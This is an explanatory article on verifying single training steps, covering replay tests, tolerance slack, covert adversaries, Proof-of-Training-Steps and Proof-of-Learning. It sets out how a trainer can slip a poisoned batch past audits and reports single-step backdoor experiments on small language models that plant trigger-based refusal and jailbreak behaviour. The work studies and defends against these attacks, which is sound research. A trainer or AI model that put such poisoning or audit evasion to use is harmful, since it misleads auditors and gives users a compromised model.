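# Checking one training step: how an auditor tests a trainer's claimed recipe, data batch and model state

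## One training step as a claim an auditor can test

Training verification checks a developer's account of what data went into a machine-learning model, what procedure the developer followed, and what state the model was in beforehand. People want these checks for different reasons. A client who pays an outside provider to adapt a language model receives a file of numbers and perhaps a plausible curve of falling error. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) point out in *REPLAYAUDIT* that neither establishes that the provider followed the agreed procedure. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) write *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* partly for regulators, who may deal with developers that have a motive to misreport their data. One worry in *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) is undisclosed data that plants a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears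 in the input.

The trainer is the party that runs the training and makes the claim. The auditor is the party that checks it. (Papers also call them prover and verifier, provider and client, or Bob and Alice.)

A single training step is a convenient unit for an audit. Once the trainer has fixed the starting state and the sequence of batches, anyone who repeats a few steps gets the same result, apart from small rounding differences. Repeating the whole run and comparing the results is much less practical. Choi and colleagues note that a government that did this routinely would need as much computing power as all developers together. A whole run also has no single right answer if the trainer leaves the starting point open. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) observe in *SciCheck* that two runs of exactly the same procedure from different random starting points end at different and equally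 valid parameters.

### What a step does

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights and written W. The OPEN-1B language model has 1.61 billion of them. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's output on an example is from the desired output. The gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases, so moving each parameter slightly in the direction opposite to its gradient lowers the loss.

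Trainers usually average the gradient over a group of examples, the batch. Batches vary enormously in size. Xia and colleagues fine-tune an existing model (that is, train it further) on 32 examples per step, while a step in the main phase of OPEN-1B's training takes in 4,718,592 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The learning rate η sets how far the parameters move. In the simplest method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), step number t is

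W(t+1) = W(t) − η · g(W(t), d)

where g(W(t), d) is the average gradient over the batch d at the current weights.

Most language models are trained with more elaborate methods. A method with momentum keeps a running sum V of past gradients and uses it to update the weights: V(t+1) = μ · V(t) + g and W(t+1) = W(t) − η · V(t+1), with μ usually near 0.9. Adam and its variant AdamW keep a count of the steps so far and two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square. They update each parameter using the first average divided by the square root of the second. These stored quantities make up the optimizer memory.

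Because of this memory, the weights and the batch alone do not determine the result of a step. Suppose one weight w = 1, the batch's gradient there is 2, η = 0.1 and μ = 0.9. If V starts at 0, the new weight is 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8. If V starts at 1, then V becomes 0.9 + 2 = 2.9 and the new weight is 0.71. An honest trainer could get either result from the same weight and batch. An auditor who holds only the weight and the batch cannot know which to expect, and a trainer who could pick V afterwards could justify a range of new weights.

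Xia and colleagues write, "A model-only snapshot is insufficient." The training state in their system holds the trainable weights, AdamW's two averages and its step counters, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the random-number generator's state, and a cursor marking the position in the data. According to Donaghy and colleagues, the data position alone takes several entries for OPEN-1B: how many documents the run has consumed from each source, how many passes it has made through each, the exact state of the generator that picks the next source, and the leftover text that does not yet fill a training window.

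Write S(t) for this full state, of which W(t) is one part. Write M for the recipe: everything other than the data that fixes the update, including the architecture, the loss function, the optimizer, settings such as the learning rate, the random seeds and the numerical format. One step is then a function F:

S(t+1) = F(S(t), M, d)

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) uses the same form, with parameters and optimizer memory as separate inputs and outputs. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses a close variant that takes the gradient as an input.

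A trainer's claim about one step is the tuple (S(t), M, d, S(t+1)), meaning that running M on batch d from S(t) produced S(t+1). The false claims of most interest are those in which the trainer actually used a different batch, d̃ ≠ d. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) pose the one-step problem in these terms in *Pots*. A claim can also be false because the trainer changed the learning rate, skipped the update, or ran extra steps between the two states.

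### The replay test

To test the claim, the auditor loads S(t), runs M on the claimed batch d, and obtains new weights Ŵ(t+1). In the basic version of the test, the auditor accepts if

‖Ŵ(t+1) − W(t+1)‖ ≤ ε

The double bars denote Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences across all parameters. The auditor needs a tolerance, ε, because two honest executions of the same step can differ in their last digits, since parallel processors add numbers in different orders and round as they go. Let ρ be an upper limit on this difference, the reproduction error. If the trainer and auditor both use the same fixed order of operations, ρ is zero and the auditor can require equality to the last bit, as Donaghy and colleagues and Xia and colleagues do.

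This form of replay requires the trainer to give the auditor the full model state, recipe and data batch. Choi and colleagues simply assume that the trainer can trust the auditor to keep them secret.

Such a test needs completeness, meaning that the auditor accepts honest claims with high probability, and soundness, meaning that the auditor rejects false claims with high probability for a stated class of adversaries. Choi and colleagues define both for whole training runs. An honest trainer must pass with probability at least 1 − δ₁, and any adversary with feasible computing power who reports a dataset other than the true one must fail with probability at least 1 − δ₂. Both δ₁ and δ₂ are far below one half. The class of adversaries matters, since the earlier Proof-of-Learning scheme targets only those who use less computation than honest training would.

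Nguyen and colleagues state the trade-off between the two properties in terms of error rates. A stricter check catches more attackers but also rejects more honest work. In the replay test, ε alone sets this trade-off. Any ε of at least ρ lets every honest step pass, and raising ε further lets more false claims pass.

Papers also differ on what counts as a false claim. Liu and Sharma count a transition as invalid when the recorded new state differs from what the declared function gives on the recorded old state and batch. By that definition, a step that the trainer ran on d̃ is valid if d would have produced the same new state. Choi and colleagues want the auditor to reject whenever the reported data differ from the true data. They therefore have to add a condition called uniqueness: the trainer must be unable to find a second dataset and recipe that would honestly yield the same weights.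 A successful replay establishes that the four entries of the tuple are consistent with each other, but it establishes which batch the trainer used only if no other batch would have been consistent with the other entries.

### The covert adversary

Choi and colleagues assume a trainer who lies only when the lie will probably go unnoticed. They take the idea from cryptography, where Aumann and Lindell introduced it in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007). Cryptographers had mostly worked with semi-honest parties, who follow the protocol but try to learn more than they should, and malicious parties, who may do anything. A covert adversary falls between the two because it may do anything but does not want to be caught. Aumann and Lindell had in mind business, finance, politics and diplomacy, where getting caught cheating damages a reputation and brings bad press.

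Their definition quantifies the risk with a deterrence factor, the minimum probability that the honest parties detect an adversary who tries to cheat. (They also write it as ε, but it is unrelated to the tolerance.) The probability has to be conditional on an attempt, because someone who cheats in only one round out of 100 gives the others nothing to detect in the other 99, and no protocol could promise to catch that person in half of all rounds. The definition still allows cheating to succeed, but the cheater runs a known risk of being caught.

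For audits of training this means that a detection rate well below 1 can be enough, provided that the trainer has enough to lose. Xia and colleagues work out how much. Suppose the trainer gains G if a false step goes unnoticed and loses Λ if the auditor finds it, which happens with probability P. For a trainer who cares only about the average outcome, cheating is a losing bet when

(1 − P) · G < P · Λ, that is, when Λ/G > (1 − P)/P.

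The penalty must exceed 19 times the gain at P = 5%, but only 1.45 times the gain at P ≈ 41%. The calculation covers a single deviation and assumes that somebody can enforce the penalty, which Xia and colleagues have not tried in practice. Deterrence depends mostly on that assumption, because a trainer who has nothing to lose is an ordinary malicious adversary and a 5% chance of detection will not stop them.

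### An example with one weight

Suppose the network has a single weight w and the loss on an example (x, y) is ½(wx − y)², so the gradient is (wx − y) · x. The optimizer is plain SGD with learning rate η = 0.1, and each batch holds one example.

| Starting weight | Example (x, y) | Gradient | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | (1, −1) | 2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | (1, −1.05) | 2.05 | 0.795 |
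| 0.8 | (2, 1) | 1.2 | 0.68 |
| 0.8 | (1, −1) | 1.8 | 0.62 |

Suppose the trainer starts at w = 1, trains on (2, 1), and reports the new weight 0.8 together with the false example (1, −1). The auditor replays the step on (1, −1) and also gets 0.8. Because the two examples give the same weight, the auditor cannot tell them apart even by requiring bitwise equality. The loss at w = 1 does differ, at 0.5 on the true example and 2 on the claimed one, but recording it would add little because a trainer who reports a false example can also report the loss that matches it.

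The coincidence depends on the starting weight, because the two gradients, 4w − 2 and w + 1, are equal only at w = 1. From w = 0.8, the examples lead to 0.68 and 0.62, so an auditor can tell them apart with any tolerance below 0.06, assuming rounding error is negligible, as it is with numbers this simple. A trainer who made the same substitution on two steps in a row, starting from w = 1, would therefore pass the check on the first step and fail it on the second.

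Suppose the trainer now falsely claims (1, −1.05) for the step from w = 1. Replay gives 0.795, which differs from the reported 0.8 by 0.005. The auditor accepts the claim if ε = 0.01 and rejects it if ε = 0.001.

### How much the tolerance lets through

For plain SGD one can say exactly how close a substituted batch has to come. Write R(d) for the weights that the trainer's machine would have returned if the trainer had really used the claimed batch. The trainer reports R(d̃), and the auditor's replay gives Ŵ. The difference splits in two:

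R(d̃) − Ŵ = [R(d̃) − R(d)] + [R(d) − Ŵ]

The first bracket is the substitution error. Both runs in it start from the same W(t) with the same learning rate, so W(t) cancels, and the size of the bracket is η‖Δg‖, where Δg = g(W(t), d̃) − g(W(t), d) is the difference between the gradients of the actual and the claimed batch. (This ignores the rounding in the final subtraction, which is small and which one can count towards ρ.) The second bracket compares two honest executions of the same step, so its size is at most ρ. By the triangle inequality, the distance that the auditor measures lies somewhere between η‖Δg‖ − ρ and η‖Δg‖ + ρ. Hence:

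- the substitution surely passes if η‖Δg‖ + ρ ≤ ε;
- the auditor surely catches it if η‖Δg‖ − ρ > ε.

When η‖Δg‖ is within ρ of ε, the outcome depends on how the rounding falls. For the claim (1, −1.05), η‖Δg‖ is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. With ρ = 0.0005, the measured distance lies between 0.0045 and 0.0055, so an auditor with ε = 0.01 always accepts, one with ε = 0.001 always rejects, and one with ε = 0.005 might accept or reject.

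The smallest tolerance that never rejects an honest step is ε = ρ. At that setting, a substitution is certain to pass only if Δg is zero, and the auditor is certain to catch it if η‖Δg‖ exceeds 2ρ. Tightening the test further without rejecting honest steps requires reducing ρ. If ρ and ε are both zero, a substituted batch passes only if it produces exactly the same update as the claimed batch.

Two ordinary features of training, batch averaging and small learning rates, keep η‖Δg‖ small. If the trainer swaps one example in a batch of B, Δg is 1/B of the difference between the two examples' gradients, so in a batch of 32 the swap changes the update by a thirty-second as much as it would in a batch of one. With ε and ρ fixed, cutting η tenfold lets gradient differences ten times as large pass the test, which is awkward because learning rates usually change during a run.

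A relative distance partly solves this problem. Choi and colleagues give a version of the test that divides the distance between the replayed and reported weights by the average length of the two moves from the starting point. For the claim (1, −1.05), the moves have lengths 0.2 and 0.205, so the relative distance is 0.005/0.2025, or about 2.5%. In exact arithmetic, the learning rate η cancels. But rounding error in the stored weights does not shrink with η, so honestly reported steps have larger relative distances when they are short.

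The two conditions also hold for a single step with momentum if both sides start from the same V, but not for Adam, because Adam divides by a quantity that depends on the batch. On Adam's first step, when the optimizer memory is empty, this division almost completely cancels the size of the gradient. Gradients of 2 and 2.05 both move the weight by about η, from 1 to 0.9. An auditor who compares the weights sees practically no difference, although the running averages in the optimizer memory differ.

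### Five ways a false claim can pass

1. Equal updates. Two different batches lead to the same new state, as (2, 1) and (1, −1) do at w = 1. Replay of that step cannot separate them at any tolerance. The auditor needs something from outside the step, such as a commitment: a short value, usually a hash, that the trainer hands over in advance and that ties them to particular data.

2. Slack in the tolerance. The batches lead to different states, but the distance is within ε. One such step may change little. Xia and colleagues object to tolerances because an adversary can accumulate small shifts, each of them inside the permitted range. If the auditor starts each replay from the state that the trainer last reported, the shifts from earlier steps are already in it.

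3. Parts of the state not compared. The auditor may compare only some layers, or the weights but not the optimizer memory. In the spot-check of Nguyen and colleagues the auditor restores weights, optimizer memory and augmentation state (which governs random changes to the training examples) at the start of a segment, but measures only how far the weights at the end are from the reported ones. Liu and Sharma hash the optimizer memory before and after every step, so that what comes out of one step has to go into the next. They need to: a swap of optimizer memory is one of the three routes for invalid updates that their soundness proof has to bound. Gaps can open in the recipe and the batch as well. When Xia and colleagues left the recipe's fingerprint out of their records, a trainer could swap the base model undetected, and when they left out the entry for the batch, data from outside the committed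 dataset got through.

4. Steps not audited. Replaying every step costs about as much as training, so auditors check a sample. If one step in 200 is false and the auditor draws 10 at random, the chance of drawing the false one is 5%. Even that figure holds only if the trainer cannot adjust the records once the draw is known. In *OVIG* (2026) the trainer therefore commits to the states at the ends of all intervals before the auditor samples any.

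5. A starting state never verified. If S(t) is already corrupt, a correct step from it still passes. Xia and colleagues note that every later step may be a faithful computation from the altered state, so a check of those steps alone turns up nothing. Choi and colleagues mention the extreme case, in which a trainer declares that the run began at the finished weights. The remedy is a starting point that the auditor has reason to trust. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* this is an initial model whose hash the client already knows, and Liu and Sharma give the auditor the complete initial state, optimizer memory included. An auditor can extend that trust forward one step at a time, but only as far as the first step that nobody has checked.

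### Harmful data that the trainer declares

The replay test does not check data quality. If a trainer declares a batch of poisoned examples and trains on exactly that batch, the replay matches and the auditor should accept the claim because it is true. Xia and colleagues put this case outside their threat model but included it as a control in their simulated audits. The detection rate was necessarily 0% because the simulation did not define such a step as a violation.

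Donaghy and colleagues say much the same of their own audit, which "does not eliminate biases from the model" but can show an auditor which biases may be present. The benefit is indirect, because a trainer who has to declare the true batch can't leave out any harmful examples it contains, but the auditor still has to inspect the data to find them. That inspection is separate work and can fail even when every replay succeeds.

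## Proof-of-Training-Steps: repeating one step on the last layers

In October 2025, Seddik and colleagues at the French research institute CEA List proposed Proof-of-Training-Steps (PoTS), a protocol that reduces the computation needed for replay by having the auditor repeat only the last part of the network. Its fairly narrow purpose is to let a supervisor catch a developer who inserts a backdoor into a language model, at the step where it happens. The auditor therefore checks each training step before the trainer begins the next.

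### The protocol

In a language model, an embedding matrix turns each token into a list of numbers, a stack of layers transforms these lists layer by layer, and a final matrix, the language modelling head, turns the result into a score for every token that could come next. The head is large because it has a row for each token in the vocabulary. Hugging Face's *Falcon3-1B-Instruct / config.json*, the settings file of one of the models in the experiments, gives a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens and lists of 2,048 numbers, so the head alone has 268 million weights.

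The auditor splits the weights W into W_early and W_late. W_late contains the head and, for a stricter check, a few of the layers just before it. One round then goes as follows.

1. The trainer and the auditor both hold the same weights W(t).
2. The trainer runs one step on a batch and updates all the layers.
3. The trainer reports the new weights W(t+1) and the recipe, which names the batch, the optimizer, the loss function, the random seeds and, where it matters, the software and hardware.
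4. The auditor loads W(t), freezes W_early (that is, holds it fixed), and runs the step on the claimed batch d. This gives the auditor's own version of the later layers, Ŵ_late(t+1).
5. The auditor accepts if ‖Ŵ_late(t+1) − W_late(t+1)‖ < ε and rejects otherwise.

This exchange does not include the optimizer's memory. Seddik and colleagues write their equations for plain SGD, which has no memory, but they train with AdamW, which does. This should not matter for a single step on a newly downloaded model, because the trainer and auditor both start with empty memory. Further into a run, the auditor would also need AdamW's running averages for the later layers, and some reason to trust that they are correct.

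### The definition

The formal definition has a trainer protocol 𝒯, an auditor protocol 𝒜 and a set of proof artifacts, which the trainer hands over to justify the step and which include the initial weights. It follows the form of Choi and colleagues' definition for whole training runs. The trainer computes (W, a) = 𝒯(M, ξ₁), where M is the recipe, W is the new weights, a is an artifact and ξ₁ is randomness that the trainer cannot avoid. The auditor computes 𝒜(M, a, W, ξ₂), where ξ₂ is randomness that the auditor controls. M here includes the batch, which is separate in the notation F(S(t), M, d), so a false batch counts as one kind of false recipe.

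Seddik and colleagues require completeness, meaning that the auditor's check succeeds with high probability when the trainer is honest. They state no matching condition for false claims, neither a δ₂ nor a class of adversaries for it to cover. They write that a valid check misses an attack only if the trainer's account is true, but nothing in the protocol guarantees this. A false batch that gives the same update as the claimed one still passes, as in the one-weight example. They call the method heuristic, which seems accurate.

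### Why freezing is harmless for one step

It may seem odd that the auditor can hold most of the network still and expect the rest to move exactly as it did for the trainer. For one step of SGD it does. Each entry of the gradient is the slope of the loss in one weight with all the others held at their current values. Both sides start at W(t), so both compute the same slopes. The trainer's full gradient has an early part and a late part, and the auditor computes only the late part:

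W_late(t+1) = W_late(t) − η · g_late(W(t), d)

The equation is the same for both, so in exact arithmetic the distance is zero. AdamW also updates each weight from that weight's own gradient and memory, so the same result holds if both sides have the same memory.

For example, suppose a network has an early weight a and a late weight b, its output is b · a · x, and its loss is ½(bax − y)². Both weights start at 1, the training example is x = 1, y = 0, and the learning rate is η = 0.1. The slope of the loss with respect to each weight is then 1. The trainer updates both weights and gets a = 0.9 and b = 0.9. The auditor leaves a at 1, updates only b, and also gets b = 0.9.

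On a second step with the same example, the trainer and auditor no longer get the same b. The trainer's a is now 0.9, which gives a slope of 0.729 in b and a new b of 0.8271. The auditor's a is still 1, so the slope is 0.9 and b becomes 0.81. The two values differ by 0.0171 even though the trainer was honest in both steps. Seddik and colleagues saw this kind of drift in Llama-3.2-1B when they let the auditor check up to four steps at once with the early layers frozen. Detection got worse as the number of steps rose, and they conclude that the auditor should check one step at a time.

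### Clipped gradients and shared weights

Even for a single step, the argument needs two conditions that ordinary language-model training often breaks.

Many trainers clip the gradient, which means that if its length exceeds a set maximum, they scale the whole gradient down to that length. In the widely used PyTorch library, the function *torch.nn.utils.clip_grad_norm_* does this, measuring the length over all the parameters it receives as if they formed a single vector. An auditor who passes it only the later layers gets a shorter vector and a different scaling factor. In the example with two weights, the full gradient (1, 1) has length 1.414. With a maximum of 1, the trainer's slope in b shrinks to 0.707 and b becomes 0.9293. The auditor's gradient has only one entry and its length is 1, so it isn't clipped and b becomes 0.9.

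The trainer could report the length of the full gradient so that the auditor can apply the same scaling factor. The auditor cannot verify that number without computing the full gradient, which freezing was meant to avoid. In plain SGD, though, a false number can change only the size of the update to the later layers, not its direction. On Adam's first step, a common factor cancels almost entirely, so an experiment limited to that step would hardly reveal the problem.

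The other condition is that each weight belongs either to the early part or to the late part. Many smaller models break this condition by using one matrix as both the input embedding and the head. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) describes this weight tying as standard practice that saves many parameters in small models, and notes that models with several billion parameters now more often keep two matrices. The gradient of a shared matrix is the sum of the contributions from its use at the input and its use at the output. Suppose a and b in the example are one shared weight. The trainer's slope is then 2, and the weight moves from 1 to 0.8. An auditor who counts only the output use gets a slope of 1 and a new weight of 0.9.

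Three of the four models in the PoTS experiments use the same matrix for the input embeddings and the output head. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists tied embeddings for both the 0.5B and the 1.5B version, and PyTorch's *llama3_2_1b*, which builds Llama-3.2-1B, ties them by default. Only Falcon3-1B has a separate head. For the other three, the auditor has to keep the matrix trainable in both of its uses, which means tracing the error back through all the frozen layers to the input. Leaving out the input contribution would take less compute, but any resulting mismatch raises the distance that an honest trainer has to stay under. The mismatch might be small, because recent work cited in *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) found that the output contribution dominates early in training, but that finding may not apply to fine-tuning, which starts from a finished model.

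### The layers left out

The acceptance test does not use the trainer's reported W_early(t+1), so accepting a step provides no evidence about those layers. Falcon3-1B has about 1.67 billion weights, based on the sizes in its settings file, and the head accounts for 16% of them. The strictest check in the experiments also covers the five layers before the head, which raises the share to about 35%. Any alteration in the early layers also carries over into the starting point of the next check.

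Seddik and colleagues justify the choice of layers by earlier findings that the last layer of a network, the head, is especially sensitive to adversarial inputs. The head is a sensible place to look for a changed batch. Its gradient at each position in the text is found by multiplying the prediction error for each token in the vocabulary by each number passed up from the layer below. If a poisoned example contains a refusal where the clean one has an answer, the step pushes up different rows of the head. But the updates to every trainable layer depend on the batch, and the experiments compare the head only with the head plus one, three or five layers before it, not with an equally large group of early layers. The trainer in these experiments also updates the whole network on the poisoned batch, so an alteration confined to the early layers remains untested.

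*Trusting What You Cannot See* closes this gap by having the provider record the intermediate results and gradients at the borders between groups of layers. The client can later pick any group and have it recomputed. To guard against poisoned data, the paper recommends checking the group at the input end of the network at every step, whereas PoTS checks the last layers. Recording lengthened the fine-tuning of a 14-billion-parameter model by 11% to 28%, depending on group size, and took up 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 examples.

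### How much damage one poisoned step does

Auditing single steps is worthwhile only if a single step can do harm. Seddik and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning four models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters for one step each, on batches of 16,384 tokens with at most 128 tokens per example. They used the BadNets method, which inserts a fixed trigger, to poison between 10% and 75% of the examples. If every example has the maximum length, a batch holds 128 examples, so 10% is about 13.

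The experiments used two kinds of backdoor: targeted refusal, in which a trigger makes the model decline legitimate requests, and jailbreaking, in which a trigger makes it comply with harmful ones. The training examples, 500 for refusal and 400 for jailbreaking, came from two public collections of instructions. The table gives the attack success rate for targeted refusal (the percentage of test requests with the trigger for which the attack worked), with standard deviations over repeated runs.

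| Model | Clean batch | 10% poisoned | 25% poisoned | 75% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.2 | 56.4 ± 30.7 | 88.1 ± 10.1 | 88.6 ± 3.9 |
| Falcon3-1B | 2.5 | 42.7 ± 20.2 | 69.8 ± 9.8 | 75.0 ± 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 15.7 ± 9.8 | 69.3 ± 14.9 | 85.4 ± 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5 | 24.5 ± 11.1 | 84.1 ± 13.7 | 87.1 ± 10.1 |

One step can be enough for the attack to work. At 10%, the outcome varies widely from run to run, and for Llama one standard deviation either side of the mean spans 26% to 87%. At 25%, the attack works in most cases on all four models.

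Larger doses of poison make the attack easier to notice. Even without the trigger, Llama refused 7.7% of ordinary requests after a batch with 10% poison, 32.0% after one with 25%, and 80.0% after one with 75%. A developer who tried out the 75% model would notice within minutes, so audits are most needed at lower doses.

The jailbreaking results are much weaker. At 10% poison, the success rate with the trigger was 18.4% for Llama, with an interval that reaches down to zero, against 5.8% after a clean batch. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the rate was slightly lower than after a clean batch. At 75% poison, the Qwen model complied with 60.6% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and 58.6% of those that did not, so the step had mostly taught it to comply with harmful requests in general.

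### What the auditor measured

To test the audit, Seddik and colleagues have an attacker train on a poisoned batch but claim a clean one. They report the distance between the attacker's later layers and the auditor's, divided by the distance between an honest trainer's later layers and the auditor's. A ratio near 1 means the auditor cannot tell the attacker from an honest trainer.

When the auditor compared only the head, the ratio rose visibly above 1 at 10% poison for Falcon and both Qwen models. For Llama it did so only at 50%, which is far too high, since poisoning 10% of the batch already produced a working backdoor in many runs. Weight tying can't fully explain the difference, because the Qwen models share their matrices too. Adding earlier layers to the comparison improved detection and let the auditor detect the attack on Llama at low poison rates as well. For Falcon, the addition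 that "significantly improved detection" was 3.7% of the parameters, or roughly one layer according to the model's settings file.

The ratio alone doesn't determine whether a step passes. The auditor also has to set ε, which the protocol places at a quantile of the distances between the auditor's own randomized training runs, in effect estimating ρ. A ratio of 1.5 would be conclusive if honest distances varied by 1%, but weak evidence if they varied by a factor of two. The quantile also sets the false alarm rate. At the 99th percentile, one honest step in a hundred fails by construction, so an honest trainer has a 63% chance of at least one rejection over 100 independent checks. Seddik and colleagues don't report how often their threshold caught an attack or how often it rejected an honest step.

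AdamW makes these distances harder to interpret because its first step moves nearly every weight by about η, whatever the size of the gradient. Two batches therefore give different results mainly for weights whose gradients have opposite signs, and those weights end up 2η apart. The distance is roughly 2η√k if there are k such weights. At the experiments' learning rate of 0.00005, opposite signs for 1% of the weights in Falcon's head would give a distance of about 0.16. Rounding can also flip signs where the gradient is close to zero, so honest runs can be further apart than the size of the rounding errors would suggest.

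*The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, credits PoTS with catching 90% of false steps using 30% of the compute of a training step. The paper's simulation assumes this detection rate, so its results are not evidence that PoTS achieves it. In the simulation, 100 trainers, half of them malicious, take turns training a small image classifier. The owner audits a tenth of the steps and gives fewer turns to trainers who fail an audit. The attack success rate fell from 99.5% to 7.2%. Each malicious step still had a 91% chance of going undetected (1 − 0.1 × 0.9), so the protection came from the accumulating penalties.

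All of these attackers trained on ordinary poisoned examples and claimed to have used a clean batch, without choosing either batch to keep the distance small.

### Hidden steps and stated limits

A trainer might also run extra steps between two checks and report only one. Seddik and colleagues tested up to three hidden poisoned steps on Qwen2.5-0.5B. Three steps produced more than three times the distance of a single poisoned step, and the share of poisoned data hardly mattered. This makes sense because the weights have moved by several steps when the auditor expects one. The check would flag extra steps on clean data for the same reason.

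"Proof-of-Training-Steps" lists three limitations. One is that the protocol fits poorly with LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights alone and trains small additional matrices. LoRA normally doesn't change the head, so the distance between the trainer's head and the auditor's is zero for every batch. Comparing the additional matrices instead avoids this problem. Xia and colleagues replayed complete LoRA steps on a model with 7 billion parameters, and in targeted checks their auditor rejected a step with a false loss report and another in which the trainer had skipped the update.

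PoTS also assumes that trainer and auditor use identical hardware, and all experiments ran on one type of processor. The tests cover only fine-tuning of small models. Seddik and colleagues say that larger models, pre-training and reinforcement learning still need testing.

### The saving, and the comparison with earlier methods

According to the abstract, checking a step is three times faster than training on it. The body of the paper qualifies this with "sometimes" and gives Falcon as the example. As a rule of thumb, running a batch forward through the network takes one unit of computation and going backward takes two more, one to trace the error back through the layers and one to compute the gradients of the weights. An auditor who checks only a separate head still needs the forward pass but can skip nearly all of the backward pass, so the check can be at most about three times faster.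 If the head shares its matrix with the input layer, the auditor has to trace the error all the way back to the input and saves only the weight-gradient unit, which makes the check about 1.5 times faster. Falcon is the only one of the four models with a separate head.

The abstract also calls Proof-of-Learning impractical because of its "requirement for full retraining". This is inaccurate, and the paper's own introduction describes the earlier methods as retraining segment by segment. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) already reduced the number of checks with Top-Q verification, in which the auditor repeats only the stretches of training with the largest updates, but retrains every layer within them. PoTS reduces the computation needed for each check, and an auditor could in principle do both.

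## Proof-of-Learning: repeating stretches of training within a distance limit

Auditing training by replaying it predates Proof-of-Training-Steps. Jia and colleagues proposed it in March 2021 as Proof-of-Learning, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) credits them with the first formal treatment of the idea. They mainly wanted a way to prove ownership of a model. If someone steals a model and claims to have trained it, both parties hold the same final weights, but only the real owner produced the thousands of intermediate states that led to them, so a record of those states is evidence of ownership. A company that trains a model on other people's computers can use the same kind of record to check that they did the work.

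Proof-of-Learning is modeled on proof-of-work, the technique behind Bitcoin mining, in which one party shows another that it has done a computation. Jia and colleagues define a dishonest spoof as a record that passes the audit but took less computation to produce than honest training. They want no such record to exist, and they want the audit to take no more computation than the training. They assume an attacker who knows the final weights, the architecture and the dataset, but not the random choices of the original run, such as batch order.

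*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) found that the protocol was weaker than its seven designers had hoped. All seven took part in this critical analysis.

### What the trainer records

The trainer saves the weights every k steps and, for every step, records which examples were in the batch, a hash of those examples, and the hyperparameters. The trainer does not record the optimizer state, although a replay with momentum or Adam needs it. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would supply training data, adds the optimizer state to each checkpoint.

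The trainer encrypts the record so that only the auditor can read it, signs it, and publishes it with a timestamp, which stops a thief from copying the record and claiming to have been first. A trainer with private data can publish only the hashes and give the auditor examples on request. The hashes prevent the trainer from making up data later to fit the checkpoints, but they do not prove that the trainer used the recorded examples, because a trainer can also record and hash a false batch during the run.

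The auditor also checks the starting point. If the trainer claims to have started from random weights, the auditor runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each layer to measure how well its weights fit the stated distribution. In the experiments, a few training steps were enough to make a network fail the test, on average seven for one network and one for the other. If the run started from an existing model, that model needs its own record.

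### Which stretches the auditor repeats

In top-Q verification, the auditor ranks the segments between checkpoints in each epoch (one pass through the dataset) by how far the weights moved, then repeats the training in the Q segments where they moved farthest. The auditor picks these because honest updates tend to be small, whereas a record pieced together from two unrelated runs has a jump where they meet.

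Jia and colleagues tested this on image classifiers that they trained for 78,000 steps (200 epochs of 390). The jump was about as large as the distance between two unrelated models, so an auditor who checked the largest update in each epoch would have found it. An auditor who checked 200 steps at random would have had a 1 in 390 chance of finding it.

The auditor repeats 200 · Q · k steps. With a checkpoint after every step (k = 1) and Q = 5, this is 1,000 steps, or 1.3% of the run, but the trainer has to store 78,000 checkpoints. The smaller network has about 270,000 weights and takes up roughly 1 megabyte, so storing all its checkpoints would take about 84 gigabytes. Saving one checkpoint per epoch would cut that to about 220 megabytes, but each epoch would then be a single segment, so checking even one segment per epoch would mean repeating the entire run.

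A small audit can also expose most of a private dataset. If every example is equally likely to be audited, the auditor sees 1 − (1 − Q·k/390)^200 of the data over the 200 epochs, which is 92% for Q = 5 and k = 1.

### The distance and the limit

At the end of a segment, the auditor measures the distance between the replayed weights and the reported ones. Jia and colleagues divide it by a reference distance, d_ref, the distance between the final weights of two models with the same architecture and data but different random starting weights and batch orders. A result of 1 means the replay is no closer to the reported weights than an unrelated model would be. The limit, which they call δ, must be above the largest error that honest replay produces and below d_ref.

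Jia and colleagues measured the error for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and for the larger ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. Each dataset has 50,000 small training images, divided into 10 classes in CIFAR-10 and 100 in CIFAR-100. Each batch held 128 images. The table gives their reported figures for the largest error as a fraction of d_ref, using Euclidean distance.

| What they repeated | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 |
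|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| The whole run | 0.955 | 0.815 |
| The whole run, with deterministic operations | 0.569 | 0.816 |

The repeated runs used the same starting weights and batches as the original runs, but still ended up almost as far from the originals as unrelated models are. Deterministic operations, which are software settings that remove some sources of randomness, helped only the smaller network. They also slowed training considerably and reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point.

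For CIFAR-10, saving one checkpoint per epoch kept the error below the 0.569 in the table, and Jia and colleagues conclude that trainers need not save every step. This seems safe only for CIFAR-10, because the scale of their corresponding plot for CIFAR-100 goes up to 15 times d_ref.

The reference distance, d_ref, is a lenient standard. When Fang and colleagues repeated the measurement for ResNet-20, independently trained models were 71.5 apart, and each model's weight vector had a length of 55.5. Two vectors of that length at right angles would be 78.5 apart, so d_ref is not far from the distance between two arbitrary models of this size. An error of 0.001 · d_ref is a distance of 0.07. Whether this is small compared with the effect of a different batch depends on the gradients, which d_ref does not measure.

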